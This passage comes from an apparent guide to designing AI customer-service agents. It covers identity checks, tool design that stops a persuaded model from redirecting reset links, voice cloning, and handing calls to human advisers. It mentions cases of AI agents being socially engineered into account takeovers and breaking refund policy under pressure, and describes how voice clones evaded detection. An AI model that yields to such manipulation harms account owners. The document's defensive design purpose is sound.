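A reset tool that took the email address from the account would have stopped the Instagram takeovers. If the tool has the form `send_reset(account, email)`, the model fills in both values, so a caller who convinces it can choose where the link goes. If the tool is `send_reset(account)` and looks up the registered address itself, the model can't enter a different one, whatever the caller says. A policy instruction to use only registered addresses is much weaker, because models in the refund experiments often broke their instructions under pressure.

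This design also lets the AI agent be more helpful. It can email a reset link to the account owner whenever anyone asks, without questioning the caller, because only someone who can open the owner's mailbox can use the link. The worst a stranger can do is cause the owner to get an unexpected email, and a limit of a few links a day keeps that from becoming a nuisance.

The record of a caller's identity checks has to end with the call. If the caller hangs up and somebody rings back from the same number, the AI agent should check identity again, because families share phones. A matching phone number can help the system find an account, but it can't show which member of the household is speaking. Callers can also fake the number that a company sees.

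### Which proofs to accept

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes detailed authentication rules for US government systems, and other organisations can choose to adopt them. The current version, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), covers logging in over a network, so an operator has to adapt it for phone conversations.

The guidelines have three levels. The lowest gives basic confidence and needs one factor, meaning something the person knows, has or is. The middle level needs two different factors. A password plus a security question doesn't qualify, because both are things a person knows. The highest adds a cryptographic key that can't leave the owner's device, which is more than most shops will need.

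The table applies the rules in NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a chapter of the same guidelines, to an AI agent.

| Proof | NIST's position | Use by an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Security questions | Services must not prompt people to use them when choosing passwords | Avoid |
| Password | The person must enter all of it, over an encrypted connection | Only on the login page or in the app |
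| Code by text or phone call | Allowed with restrictions; at least six digits, used once, within ten minutes | Good enough for ordinary changes |
| Code by email | Not for authentication, but allowed for account recovery | Password resets |
| Tapping "approve" on a phone | No longer acceptable without transferring a code | Have the caller enter a code |
| Voice or another biometric | Only together with a physical device | Never by itself |

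Many call centres ask for only some characters of a password, such as the second and fifth, so that the adviser never hears all of it. This conflicts with NIST's rules, which require the complete password. An operator can satisfy both concerns by having callers sign in on the app and never asking for a password during a conversation.

Security questions are poor at keeping impostors out and at letting real customers in. In 2015 Joseph Bonneau and colleagues at Google found that a single guess, "pizza", would match almost 20% of English-speaking users' answers about their favourite food. They also found that 40% of English-speaking users in the United States couldn't remember their answers when they needed them. The questions are probably worse now, because another decade of data leaks and social media posts has exposed more of the answers.

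Fraudsters can also get hold of codes sent by text message. A fraudster can persuade a phone company to move the owner's number to a new SIM card, so NIST advises services to check for a recent SIM change before they rely on a text. A fraudster can also call the owner, pretend to be the bank and ask for the code. An AI agent that has customers read codes aloud gets them used to telling codes to someone on the phone. It should have them type the code on the keypad instead, and the text should explain what the code will do: "This code changes the email address on your account. Never tell it to anyone who calls you."

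People who receive a stream of approval requests sometimes accept one just to make them stop, so NIST no longer allows approval by a simple tap. A caller who has to copy a code from one device to another must at least be taking part in the conversation.

### Cloned voices

Some banks recognise customers by voice. They store a voiceprint, a set of numbers that summarises how a customer sounds, and compare each new call with it. This suits callers who forget passwords and takes no effort from someone who is upset. But a voice isn't a secret, and software can now copy one from a short recording.

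In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own Lloyds Bank account using his date of birth and an AI copy of his voice. The same year, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner at the University of Waterloo tested voice clones they had altered to evade software that detects synthetic speech. A single four-second attempt against Amazon Connect, a call centre product, worked about 10% of the time, and attacks lasting under 30 seconds worked more than 40% of the time. Defences and cloning tools have both changed since then, so these rates may not hold today.

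Having a human adviser listen to the caller's voice doesn't help much. Sarah Barrington and colleagues found in 2025 that people mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time, and recognised clones as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. An adviser who has never met the customer also has no memory of their voice to compare it with.

An operator could use software to check for signs of voice cloning but shouldn't turn callers away on that evidence alone. Some people who have lost their speech through illness talk through a synthesiser, and a few use a copy of their own former voice. Other customers may have an AI assistant make the call for them. If an operator suspects cloning, it has good reason to ask for a code, which an honest caller can supply however they sound.

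Voice cloning matters much less if the operator doesn't treat a caller's voice as proof of identity. Dhagat and colleagues' banking agent relies on the phone number and a PIN instead. It turned away callers with wrong PINs, but a fraudster who may have tricked the customer into revealing the right one is harder to stop. Callers can fake a phone number, which leaves the PIN as the only real barrier. To find out how safe its voice agent is, a bank should therefore give testers a customer's correct PIN and a cloned voice, and see what they can change.

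### Stronger checks for riskier changes

The identity check should depend on how much damage the requested action could do, because asking every caller for two proofs of identity would make people give up on simple tasks. The table gives a possible scheme for a company that holds customers' payment details.

| Request | Proof needed first | What the system does afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the return policy | None | Nothing |
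| Send a reset link to the address on file | None | Nothing more, because the link alerts the owner |
| Freeze a card or lock an account | Enough detail to find the account | Sends a notice with a way to undo it |
| Refund to the original card | One factor | Sends a notice |
| Change where an order goes | One factor, or two for expensive goods | Notifies existing contacts |
| Replace an email address or phone number | Two factors | Notifies old contacts and holds payments for 72 hours |
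| Remove two-factor authentication | Two factors, one of them a saved recovery code, or an identity check by an adviser | Notifies every contact and holds payments for a week |

Mei Patel's AI agent corrected the address on her profile after hearing a name and a ZIP code. Under this scheme, those two details together would not count as even one authentication factor.

New contact details need a strong check because whoever controls them will receive the next code. For this reason, NIST treats a change of phone number as adding a new means of authentication. In the Clorox calls, the desk allegedly switched the employee's number, which would have been more dangerous than any single password reset because future codes would go to the intruder.

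Freezing a card is at the other extreme. It protects money and the customer can reverse it later, so it shouldn't require a PIN, although it does in Dhagat and colleagues' design. Requiring less proof lets a prankster freeze another person's card, but that is far less harmful than leaving a thief with a working one.

The notice after a change has to reach the old contact, because an intruder will be reading the new one. It should let the owner cancel the change with one tap, without having to queue for an adviser. It shouldn't reveal the new address or number, since the old contact may belong to somebody the customer is hiding from. (A partner who knows the password and holds the phone will pass most of these checks anyway.)

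A notice helps only if the owner reads it in time to act, so the system also needs the delay. During the 72 hours, the customer can still log in, see their orders and contact the company, but nobody can move money or change the contact details again. Most honest customers who change their email address don't need to withdraw all their money the same day. For the few who do, perhaps to pay rent, an adviser can lift the hold after another check.

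### Guesses and hints

A six-digit code has a million possible values, so five guesses have about a 1 in 200,000 chance of success. NIST allows at most 100 failures in a row, which would still give a guesser only a 1 in 10,000 chance. A service must also keep counting failures when it issues a new code. Otherwise, an impostor could request a new code after every few failures and keep guessing indefinitely.

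The limit on guesses has to apply to the account, not just to each call, because an impostor can ring again. Even then, someone who makes five guesses on each of 100,000 accounts has a 39% chance of getting into at least one, so the operator should also watch for a rise in failures across all accounts. This attack would be hard to miss, since 100,000 customers would receive codes they hadn't asked for.

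If five failures locked the whole account, anyone could lock a customer out by failing on purpose. It is better to block only the code for an hour or so and leave other ways to verify identity. This also helps a distressed caller who keeps mixing up the digits.

When an identity check fails, an AI agent should never tell the caller which detail was wrong. Suppose an impostor has narrowed two details down to 100 possibilities each. If the agent says only "I couldn't match those details", there are 10,000 combinations to try. If it also says which detail was wrong, the impostor can work out each one separately, in at most 200 guesses. Language models are prone to this mistake because giving a hint looks like good service. The surest way to prevent it is to have the authentication service send the model only a pass or fail result.

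The AI agent should also avoid reading out contact details. "I've sent a code to the number on your account" is enough for the owner, who knows the number. An impostor who hears even part of an email address may learn which mailbox to attack next. Where having an account is itself sensitive, as with a clinic or a dating site, the AI agent should give the same reply whether or not the account exists.

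### Owners who have lost their phone and email

These checks are hard on people who can no longer receive a code. Someone whose phone was stolen and whose only email address belonged to a former employer will fail every automatic check on their own account. Meta had a decent reason for building its assistant, because recovering a locked Instagram account could take weeks of dealing with an automated ticket system, according to a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security. CPO Magazine reports that after the takeovers, one user complained of spending six hours trying to reach a person while the AI support sent four broken links.

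As a made-up example of the trade-off, suppose that 10,000 people a month say they have lost access to every contact method on their account, and 200 of them are impostors. A strict process stops 95% of the impostors but wrongly rejects 10% of the real owners. A looser process stops 80% of the impostors and wrongly rejects 3% of the owners.

| Process | Impostors who get in | Owners wrongly rejected |
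|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 980 |
| Looser | 40 | 294 |

The strict process prevents 30 takeovers a month but wrongly rejects 686 more owners, so it is the better choice only if one takeover does more harm than about 23 wrongful rejections. That is easy to believe for a bank account that holds someone's savings, but it probably isn't true for an account with a pizza chain.

The trade-off is much less severe if a rejection only sends the owner to a slower route. NIST's guidelines allow several such routes. Customers can save one-time recovery codes on paper in advance, or name a trusted person to receive a code for them. The company can also repeat the identity check it made when the customer joined, for example by comparing a passport with its records.

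That last option doesn't work when the company never checked anyone's identity, as with most social media accounts. Asking for a video of the caller's face instead is risky, since a face is no more secret than a voice. Malwarebytes reports that attackers apparently got past Instagram's extra checks with fake videos made from pictures that the owners had posted. If an operator has only public photos to compare with, it should rely more on a waiting period, by notifying every old contact, waiting a week and restoring access if nobody objects.

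The best time to solve this is before anything goes wrong. When a customer has authenticated and the call is going well, the AI agent can say, "You have only one contact on your account. Would you like to add another, in case you lose your phone?" Customers who add a second contact are less likely to need the slow route later.

During a lockout, the AI agent should say plainly that it can't restore access itself, explain what an adviser will ask for and offer to transfer the caller. It shouldn't suggest that the caller is lying, because 98% of callers in this position in the example are telling the truth.

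### One reset request in two designs

Someone opens a chat with a travel company and writes, "Hi, it's Daniel Osei. I've changed jobs and lost my old work email. Can you send the password reset to my new address?" The account holds 90,000 loyalty points and a saved card. The message could be from Osei or from someone who saw online that he changed jobs.

In the weak design, the reset tool can send a link to any address, and the policy requires the model to confirm a date of birth and a postcode first. The caller gets the postcode wrong. The AI agent replies, "The date of birth matches, but that isn't the postcode we have," and the caller tries another, which matches. The tool sends the link to the new address, and no notice goes to the old one. If the caller is an impostor, the points could be gone in ten minutes, and the real Osei will find out when his password stops working.

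A sound design lets the tool send a reset link only to the address on file. The AI agent says, "I've sent a reset link to the email on the account. I can't send it anywhere else, but if you've lost access to that email, I can text a code to the phone number we have. You can enter the code in the box below." The agent doesn't accuse the caller of anything or ask for a date of birth, which an impostor could have looked up.

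If Osei still has his phone, he enters the code in a form that the model can't read. The code counts as one factor, but replacing the email address requires two, so the system also asks for his current password on the company's login page. He still remembers it, and had only asked for a reset because the site kept sending codes to his old email. The system then adds the new address, sends notices to the old address and his phone, and holds the points for 72 hours. His existing bookings don't change, so he can still fly the next morning.

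An impostor doesn't have Osei's phone or password. He may write that he is at the airport, that his daughter is ill and that another assistant has already approved the change. Even if the AI agent believes him, it has no tool to send him the link. It can offer him the same identity check it would offer Osei if Osei had lost everything, in which an adviser compares the person's passport with the one on earlier bookings. If the impostor leaves at that point, the only result is that Osei gets a reset email he didn't ask for.

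## Handing a call to a person

The travel company can offer Daniel Osei a passport check only if an adviser is free. Karen Doyle's call also depended on someone joining within two minutes. An AI agent that recognises a problem it can't solve still has to start the handoff early enough, find the right adviser and tell them what has happened.

### When to transfer a call

The AI agent should transfer a call when the caller asks for a person, may be in danger or needs a decision that the agent has no authority to make, or when the agent has failed repeatedly.

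A caller's request for a person should be enough by itself to trigger a transfer. By default, Salesforce's voice agent transfers the call immediately and skips any other instructions, according to the company's guide *The Art of the Handoff*. An operator can instead make the transfer wait until the caller has given an email address or the AI agent has opened a case. Salesforce promotes this option as a way to make the AI agent a better "gatekeeper" and reduce transfers.

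The email address is useful to the adviser, but the AI agent shouldn't require it before transferring the call. Someone calling because they have lost access to their email could get stuck, and in Spain the delay might breach the caller's right to speak to a person. The agent can ask for the address while the caller waits for an adviser.

A clear sign that the caller is in danger justifies bringing in an adviser at once, but if the sign is weaker, it makes sense for the agent to ask the caller a question first.

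**The AI agent keeps failing.** Two failures at the same step are a reasonable limit before transferring the call, such as a tool returning an error twice or the caller having to correct the same detail twice. Software should keep the count, because a model can miscount in a long conversation. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer service system in which software counts clarifying questions and requests for a person, then applies fixed rules to determine whether to transfer.

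The system resets its failure counts when the subject changes. A caller who fails once each at a refund, an address change and a cancellation might never reach the limit, so an operator should also count failures across the whole call. The rules also shouldn't override a clear request for a person.

Uncertainty about what the caller said is a weaker reason to transfer. Von Maltitz (2026), head of the South African vendor 1Stream, recommends in *Why advanced AI voice bots so easily become (polite) high-tech roadblocks* that when the system is less than 80% sure it has understood an instruction, it should be blocked from changing a record and the call should pass to a person. Blocking the change is sensible, but a transfer takes up a person's time, so an AI agent that is unsure whether a house number is 443 or 445 should read the number back first.

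**A person has to decide** on refunds above the AI agent's cap, exceptions to policy and possible debt write-offs. The adviser who answers must have the authority that the AI agent lacks. Transferring the hotel guest with the sick mother wastes her time if the front desk can only read her the same rule.

*SCOPE* (2026), which turns written policies into automatic checks, counts a reply as an escalation if it connects the customer to a person, opens a ticket that a person will handle, or tells the customer that a person will be in touch. Giving out a phone number, an email address or a link to a general support page doesn't count. When a caller is in danger, opening a ticket shouldn't count either.

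Some companies judge an AI agent by how few calls it transfers. This gives the team that tunes the agent a reason to make it keep callers it can't help. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) calls it a common misconception that many handoffs mean the AI has failed, and argues that the system should start a handoff before a frustrated user has to keep asking.

### Cold and warm transfers

Suppose Nadia Khan's prepayment electricity meter runs out of credit at 6 pm, and she has a baby at home. The AI agent tries twice to send emergency credit, but the meter doesn't respond.

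In a cold transfer, the AI agent says "Transferring you now" and leaves the call. Khan listens to music for eleven minutes without knowing how long the wait will be. The adviser sees only her phone number, so he asks for her name, her address and the problem. He then tries the emergency credit a third time, because his screen doesn't show that it has already failed twice. When it fails again, he finds that another team deals with faulty meters, so he sends her to a second queue.

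AI voice agents differ in how much information they pass to the adviser who takes over a call. Aircall, which sells phone software to businesses, says in its help pages that its agent passes on basic details such as the reason for the transfer, but not the conversation. Salesforce's agent passes on everything the caller said, every action it attempted, the data it retrieved and a summary, according to the company's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About Agentforce Voice*.

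An adviser has only a few seconds before speaking, so the summary matters more than the transcript. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including the original request word for word, what the AI has done and failed to do, why it is handing over, the current state of the task, and a suggested next step that it labels as a suggestion. For Khan, the summary could read:

> The caller said, "I need the electric back on tonight." She says her credit ran out at 6 pm and she has a baby at home. Emergency credit failed at 18:41 and 18:44 because the meter didn't respond. She passed a texted code check at 18:39. I suggest an engineer visit tonight.

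The summary separates what Khan says from what the system recorded, since either could be wrong. It also leaves out her mood. The label "aggressive caller" would put the adviser on guard before she spoke to him, and he couldn't tell from it whether she had made a threat or just raised her voice. If she had made a threat, the summary should quote it.

A warm handoff then goes like this:

1. The AI agent finds out who is free in the right team, and how long the wait is, before it offers the transfer.
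2. It tells the caller what will happen and why: "I can't reach your meter from here. Sam on our meter team can help, and he'll join us in about three minutes."
3. It sends Sam the summary and stays on the line.
4. Sam joins, gives his name and repeats the main point: "So your meter ran out at six and won't take the emergency credit?"
5. The AI agent leaves once Khan has answered him.

Sam repeats the problem because he may not have read or understood the summary. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) looked at the handover features of Microsoft Copilot Studio, Intercom's Fin and Salesforce's Agentforce. Their documentation shows how the adviser gets the context, but does not show that the adviser has understood it.

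Giving his name also shows Khan that she has reached a person. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* summarises an experiment with 138 advisers and more than 250,000 chats, in which some advisers got AI suggestions for their replies. When these advisers took over from a failed chatbot and answered very quickly, customers suspected they were still talking to a bot. Slower replies improved customers' mood, but it makes more sense for the adviser to introduce himself than to make people wait on purpose.

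### Transfers that come too late

The best evidence on timing comes from *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, the field experiment at Alibaba. In August 2024, 302 of the company's customer service workers each supervised an AI agent that answered some of their simpler chats. The workers took over a chat when monitoring software raised an alarm or when they chose to. The researchers compared these chats with similar ones that a person had handled from the start.

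| Why the worker took over | Share of chats | Time taken | Customers who came back within a week | Rating out of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm: the problem was beyond the AI agent | 44% | +19% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Alarm: the customer was frustrated | 9% | +41% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| The worker chose to step in | 12% | +10% | −3 points, borderline | −0.52 |
| Nobody took over | 35% | −65% | No clear change | −0.86 |

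(The times are differences in logarithms, which the paper reads as percentages. Converted properly, the 41% increase is about 50% and the 65% reduction is about 48%.)

The frustration alarm tended to go off late in the chat, when the customer was already fed up. Workers put in less effort after it than after a technical alarm. They sent an average of 8.9 messages instead of 10.0 and did less to find out what was wrong or offer a solution, though they showed about as much empathy. The researchers suspect that people stop trying when a chat looks beyond saving.

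The table probably exaggerates how much an earlier transfer would help. Customers who become frustrated with an AI agent may be harder to please whoever answers, and the researchers could match chats only on things like the type of issue and the customer's history. The AI agent in the study also dates from 2024. Still, offering a transfer early has little downside. At the first clear sign that a caller is losing patience, an AI agent can ask, "Would you rather talk to someone?"

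### When nobody is free

An AI agent should never transfer a caller to a closed queue. At night, it can say that the team opens at eight and offer a callback at a time the caller chooses. It should text the caller a reference number and do whatever it can to stop the problem from getting worse, such as freezing a lost card. A specific team has to be responsible for the callback, and the system should alert a supervisor if nobody has called back by the agreed time.

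During the day, the usual problem is a full queue. The AI agent should tell the caller the expected wait and offer a callback that keeps their place. If the caller chooses to hold and nobody has answered by the end of that wait, the agent should come back on the line rather than leave them listening to music. It can then apologise and offer the callback again.

How much night cover an operator needs depends on what can go wrong for its customers. Khan isn't in immediate danger, but a house with a baby can't go without electricity until Monday. Her energy supplier therefore needs someone on duty all night who can send an engineer. A clothes shop needs only the on-call employee for callers in danger.

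### What transfers cost

Suppose an operator receives 100,000 calls a month and each transferred call takes 12 minutes of an adviser's time. Transferring all 2,176 calls flagged by the crisis detector described earlier would take 435 adviser hours a month. If the AI agent asks a follow-up question first and transfers only the 271 callers who are still flagged, the total falls to 54 hours.

Asking the question saves 381 adviser hours but misses nine callers in a real crisis. Transferring everyone would reach those nine, but would take about 42 adviser hours for each of them. At an assumed £20 an hour, that is roughly £850 per caller, which some operators would think well worth paying. The stronger objection to transferring everyone is that it takes adviser time away from other callers in the queue, some of whom are also in danger.

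Twelve minutes is also too short for a serious crisis. If the 171 real crises took 40 minutes each, the smaller total would rise from 54 hours to 134.

Ordinary requests for a person take up far more adviser time than either approach to crisis calls. If one caller in ten asks for a person, that means 10,000 transfers and 2,000 adviser hours a month. An operator that wants to save staff time should therefore start by fixing the failures that make people give up on the AI agent, and should readily transfer callers who may be in danger.

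### A transfer is not proof of identity

When a call arrives from the company's own system with a customer's name on the screen, an adviser may assume that someone has checked who the caller is. The Salesforce guide encourages this assumption by saying that advisers will receive calls that are already "verified". In its example of email verification, however, the AI agent only has to collect an email address, which an impostor can supply as easily as the customer can.

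Suppose someone pretending to be Daniel Osei fails the texted code and asks for a person. If the summary reads "Daniel Osei has lost his phone and needs a new email address on his account", the adviser will think the company has verified the impostor's story. It should read "The caller says he is Daniel Osei. He failed one code and has not passed any identity check." The authentication service should fill in the part about identity, because the model might write down whatever the caller told it.

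A caller who has passed an identity check shouldn't have to repeat it after a handoff. The adviser's tools can read the same record of the check as the AI agent's, with the same expiry time, and should refuse the same actions if there is no valid record. Otherwise, a fraudster who can't get past the AI agent could succeed by persuading a sympathetic adviser. Callers in danger can reach an adviser without any check, and the adviser can help them without opening their account.

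A callback needs a new identity check, like any other call. The customer also needs to know that the call is genuine, since fraudsters often pretend to be the company. The AI agent can give the customer a short reference for the adviser to quote when they ring back.

### Keeping flagged callers away from staff

An operator can also use its flags to keep callers away from advisers. It can move flagged callers to the back of the queue, block their numbers, or leave them with the AI agent no matter how often they ask for a person.

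There is a decent case for letting some callers reach only the AI agent. Advisers hear fewer insults, and one person who rings 40 times a day can't keep everyone else waiting. The restriction is also less harsh than it was when blocked callers got no service at all, because they can still get a refund or change a booking through the AI agent at any hour.

Callers with the worst problems are often the angriest, and sometimes the AI agent has made them angry. In *Angry callers, complex calls* (Isaacs, 2026), Sean O'Brady, who studies call centre work at McMaster University, says that companies are making it harder to reach staff and pushing customers towards chatbots even when the chatbots have problems, which increases the tension once a customer gets through. A filter that sends angry callers back to the AI agent will therefore send back many whom the agent has already failed to help.

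A filter that puts suspected abusers in a deliberately slow queue will also catch many people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose 1% of 100,000 callers are abusive, and the filter flags 90% of them but also wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It flags 900 abusive callers and 1,980 others, so more than two-thirds of the people it holds back are innocent. They can't complain, because nobody has told them about the decision and the queue sounds like any other slow queue. The operator may then take the lack of complaints as a sign that the filter works.

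Automatic flags should therefore never reduce a caller's access to staff. They can warn an adviser or send the call to someone with more training. A person who has reviewed the recordings can restrict a caller, as long as the restriction meets some conditions:

- **Notice.** The company tells the caller in writing what they did, what they can no longer do and how they can still get help.
- **Time limit.** The restriction ends automatically unless a person renews it. Six months, as at the UK's parliamentary ombudsman, may suit someone who has threatened staff, but a month is plenty for a shopper who swore at them. A block on a phone number should last only a few days, since other people may use it.
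- **Appeal.** Someone who didn't make the decision reviews it by a fixed date. The caller must be able to appeal through a channel that the restriction leaves open, so a form behind a login is no use to someone who is locked out.
- **Exceptions.** Emergencies and reports of stolen cards always get through.

The operator should not send suspected impostors a notice explaining what gave them away, because it would help them try again. The operator can rely on the account's checks, holds and alerts instead.

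### Advisers who now get the hardest calls

An AI agent can make an adviser's job harder without making any caller angrier. Suppose 200 calls in every 1,000 are hard, so an adviser who takes 40 calls a day gets eight hard ones. If the AI agent resolves 600 of the 800 easy calls, half of the remaining 400 are hard, and an adviser who still takes 40 calls a day gets 20 hard ones. The real number would be lower because hard calls take longer, but the adviser would lose most of the easy calls that used to come between hard ones.

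Early evidence suggests that advisers do notice. Lee (2026), in *S. Korea*, reports a survey of 168 call centre workers by the Federation of Korean Trade Unions in autumn 2025. Average daily complaints rose 18%, from 8.55 before AI to 10.08 afterwards, and 60.8% of workers said that conditions had got worse. A union has an interest in that result, and workers may misremember how many complaints they used to get. But the same institute surveyed 706 customers who had used call centre AI and found 54.2% dissatisfied and only 18% satisfied, which may explain some of the extra complaints.

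O'Brady also reports that many call centre workers are on medication and that a growing number are taking stress leave, though the interview gives no figures. *When AI Gets Smarter, Agents Get Burnout* (Pasto, 2026), an opinion piece by an analyst at the research firm Forrester, argues that automation has left advisers in a permanent "escalation" role. Managers and staff seem to want different things. Gartner (2026) found that 85% of customer service leaders are expanding advisers' responsibilities. The trade publication CX Dive reports other Gartner research, which found that 60% of employees don't want more complex tasks.

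AI tools that help advisers during calls may not make up for this. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant in an Organization's Call*, interviewed 13 workers at a Chinese power company's call centre. The assistant saved them typing and memorising, but gave them new things to learn and comply with and added psychological strain.

The Alibaba experiment is more encouraging. Workers who supervised an AI agent finished their other chats 1.8% faster, and customers rated those chats 0.09 points higher, apparently because the workers switched between chats less. However, the AI agent handled only a small share of their chats. The researchers expect that workers who only supervised AI agents would step in sooner, but would also lose some of their skills and risk exhaustion, which the experiment didn't measure.

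The simplest way to protect advisers is to leave them some easy calls, even though the AI agent could handle those at lower cost. CX Dive reports that some companies are considering routing an easier call to an adviser after a difficult one, though a Deloitte consultant warns that this may be hard to do at scale. An operator can start with the worst cases. An adviser who has just spent 40 minutes with a suicidal caller should not get a caller making threats next, and the system needs only the recorded reason for each transfer to prevent this.

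### Companies that brought people back

Klarna, the Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its chatbot did the work of 700 people. A year later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality" (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). He wanted customers to know they could always reach a person.

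The change was smaller than it sounded. Klarna had two new freelance advisers at that point, and a spokesperson told Ivanova that the company was still "very much" AI-first. Klarna had also never stopped relying on people to answer its customers. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Siemiatkowski hoped on-demand workers would eventually replace the few thousand advisers Klarna used through outside contractors.

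In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this and took the case to the workplace tribunal, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. The bank then apologised to the staff and let them keep their jobs. It told HRD that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" (*CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*).

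Even the bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week doesn't obviously support 45 job cuts. At 12 minutes a call, that is 400 hours of work a week, enough for about a dozen full-time advisers. The bank's calls may be longer, but they would have to average more than 45 minutes to fill 45 full-time jobs.

Most companies haven't cut their staff because of AI. In a Gartner survey of 275 customer service leaders, reported by Gibson (2026) in *AI's effect on customer service headcount*, 21% had done so, by an average of 16.7% over 18 months. Seven percent had rehired people after earlier cuts, and 11% planned to. If all of the 7% had made those cuts because of AI, a third of the companies that cut staff for that reason have already rehired people. But nobody knows how common such rehiring is, partly because companies don't always announce it, according to Bussewitz (2026) in *What to consider if a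 company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back*.

An operator that cuts staff too early can't quickly reverse the decision, because it has to recruit and train new advisers. In the meantime, the AI agent will be transferring calls to a team too small to answer them.

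## Deciding what comes first when needs conflict

An AI agent often has to act before a human adviser is free, and a single call can give it reasons to do opposite things. For example, a caller in tears may need money tonight but fail the identity check, while another may pass every check but be trying to find a partner who has left him.

An operator can settle most of these conflicts in advance with three rules, in this order:

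1. **Help with immediate danger comes first and needs no proof of identity.**
2. **Access to an account depends on proof, never on emotion.** Crying or pleading doesn't open an account, and shouting doesn't close one.
3. **Customers get what the company owes them, however they behave.** Abuse may change the AI agent's tone, or move the customer from phone to email, but it doesn't cancel a refund.

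The order reflects how hard each mistake is to undo. Death is permanent, nobody can take back an address once a stalker has it, and customers often never recover stolen money. A delayed refund is annoying, but the operator can still pay it.

The first two rules rarely conflict, because the crisis steps don't involve giving the caller access to an account. They conflict only when a caller in danger needs the money or information that the second rule protects.

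### A sobbing caller who needs money tonight

A woman rings her bank's AI agent at 9 pm, sobbing. She says she has just left a violent partner and needs £200 for a hotel. Her phone and cards are still at home, so she can't receive a code, and she fails the other identity checks.

The case for paying is strong. If she is telling the truth, the money is hers, and without it she may sleep outside or go back to him. People who leave in a hurry are also likely to leave their phones behind, so some of the customers who most need to pass the check will fail it.

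But anyone can tell the same story. If the AI agent pays callers because they cry, fraudsters will fake distress to get the money, and the £200 will come from other customers who may be just as desperate.

The bank could protect those customers by paying from its own funds. If half of such callers are honest, it loses £200 to fraud for each genuine caller it helps. If word spreads and only one in 20 is honest, it loses £3,800. That may still be worth paying to keep somebody out of a violent home. But the honest share could keep falling, so an adviser should decide and the fund needs a daily limit.

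The bank can also offer help that is worth little to a fraudster, such as booking the hotel room itself. Australia has a similar arrangement for prepaid mobiles. Phone companies there normally supply them only after an identity check, but guidance from the communications regulator, ACMA's *Domestic, Family and Sexual Violence Standard* (2026), lets them skip the check if a shelter or similar organisation provides the phone and reasonably believes the person is affected by family violence. The service normally lasts only 30 days, which limits what a liar can gain.

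The AI agent should first ask the woman whether she is safe where she is, and alert an adviser. It can then say, "I can't take money from the account until we've confirmed who you are. I can freeze the cards you left behind, if you'd like. Amir is joining us now, and he can look at a hotel for tonight."

### A refund and a threat of self-harm

A shop has refused a customer's £60 refund. He calls the AI agent several names and says he will kill himself unless it pays.

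A caller who threatens suicide to get a £60 refund may mean it, and the money is trivial next to a life, but a refund doesn't make a suicidal person safe. Paying could end the call while he is still in danger. A refund would also give callers who mention suicide money that the shop refuses to people who suffer quietly. Once callers learned that the threat worked, others would copy it.

When a caller threatens to kill himself unless he gets a refund, the AI agent should deal with the danger and the refund separately. It should follow the same crisis steps as it would if he hadn't mentioned money, and never test whether he is bluffing. Someone who uses a threat as pressure may also be suicidal, so his motive is weak evidence of how much danger he is in.

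The shop then decides the refund on the facts. If it owes him the money, it should pay promptly and not hold back for fear of rewarding the threat. If it doesn't owe him anything, he gets the same review as anyone else. The AI agent can tell him, "We'll look at your refund properly, whatever you tell me about how you're feeling. Right now I want to know if you're safe."

A human adviser might still pay the £60 as a gesture while the caller is in danger, and it would be hard to blame them. The AI agent shouldn't have that option, because if it pays in response to a threat, anyone who learns what to say can get the same payment. It can pause a late fee or a collections letter, as Karen Doyle's lender did, since a liar gains little from a short delay.

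### A scam victim with a coach on the line

A retired man asks his bank's AI agent to move £18,000 to a new account. He passes every check because he is the real customer. A criminal he believes is his investment adviser is listening on another phone.

ANZ's *Would I lie to you?* (2026) reports that criminals are increasingly coaching the Australian bank's customers on what to tell staff. They spend days or weeks winning a victim's trust, then supply cover stories and answers. In cryptocurrency scams, they may tell victims to say that nobody is helping them and that they have done their own research. Some customers wear headphones into branches and receive instructions as they talk to staff.

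The money belongs to the caller, and many unusual payments are genuine. A delay could make an honest customer lose a house purchase. But a scam victim may never recover the money. British victims of investment scams got back only 48% of their losses in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banking trade body. When the bank has concrete grounds for suspicion, pausing the payment is better than making it, because the caller can still make it later in the week.

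British banks can delay a payment by up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer is being dishonest. The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) says that an unusual payment justifies questions but not, by itself, a delay. The bank must tell the customer about the delay and cover any interest or charges it directly causes. It can use the time to contact the customer or the police, and to talk the customer out of paying. Persuasion matters because a victim whose bank refuses the payment may make it through another bank.

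The evidence that warnings work is encouraging but inconclusive. UK Finance reports that losses to criminals posing as police or bank staff fell from £137 million in 2021 to £56 million in 2025, and attributes much of the fall to publicity and warnings during payments. Over the same period, investment scam losses rose from £172 million to £222 million. Total losses from payments that victims made themselves fell only from £583 million to £576 million, so criminals may have switched to scams that the warnings don't cover.

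Figures from other countries have similar problems:

- Customers of National Australia Bank abandoned A$48.5 million of payments in two months after seeing alerts, according to NAB's *Scam warnings drive almost $50million in abandoned payments* (2025). Some of those payments may have been genuine, and some customers may have paid another way.
- A Singapore scheme texted more than 14,200 likely victims in the first half of 2025 and helped avert S$145 million in losses, Fintech News Singapore reports. That is about S$10,000 a person, and it depends on an estimate of what they would otherwise have lost.
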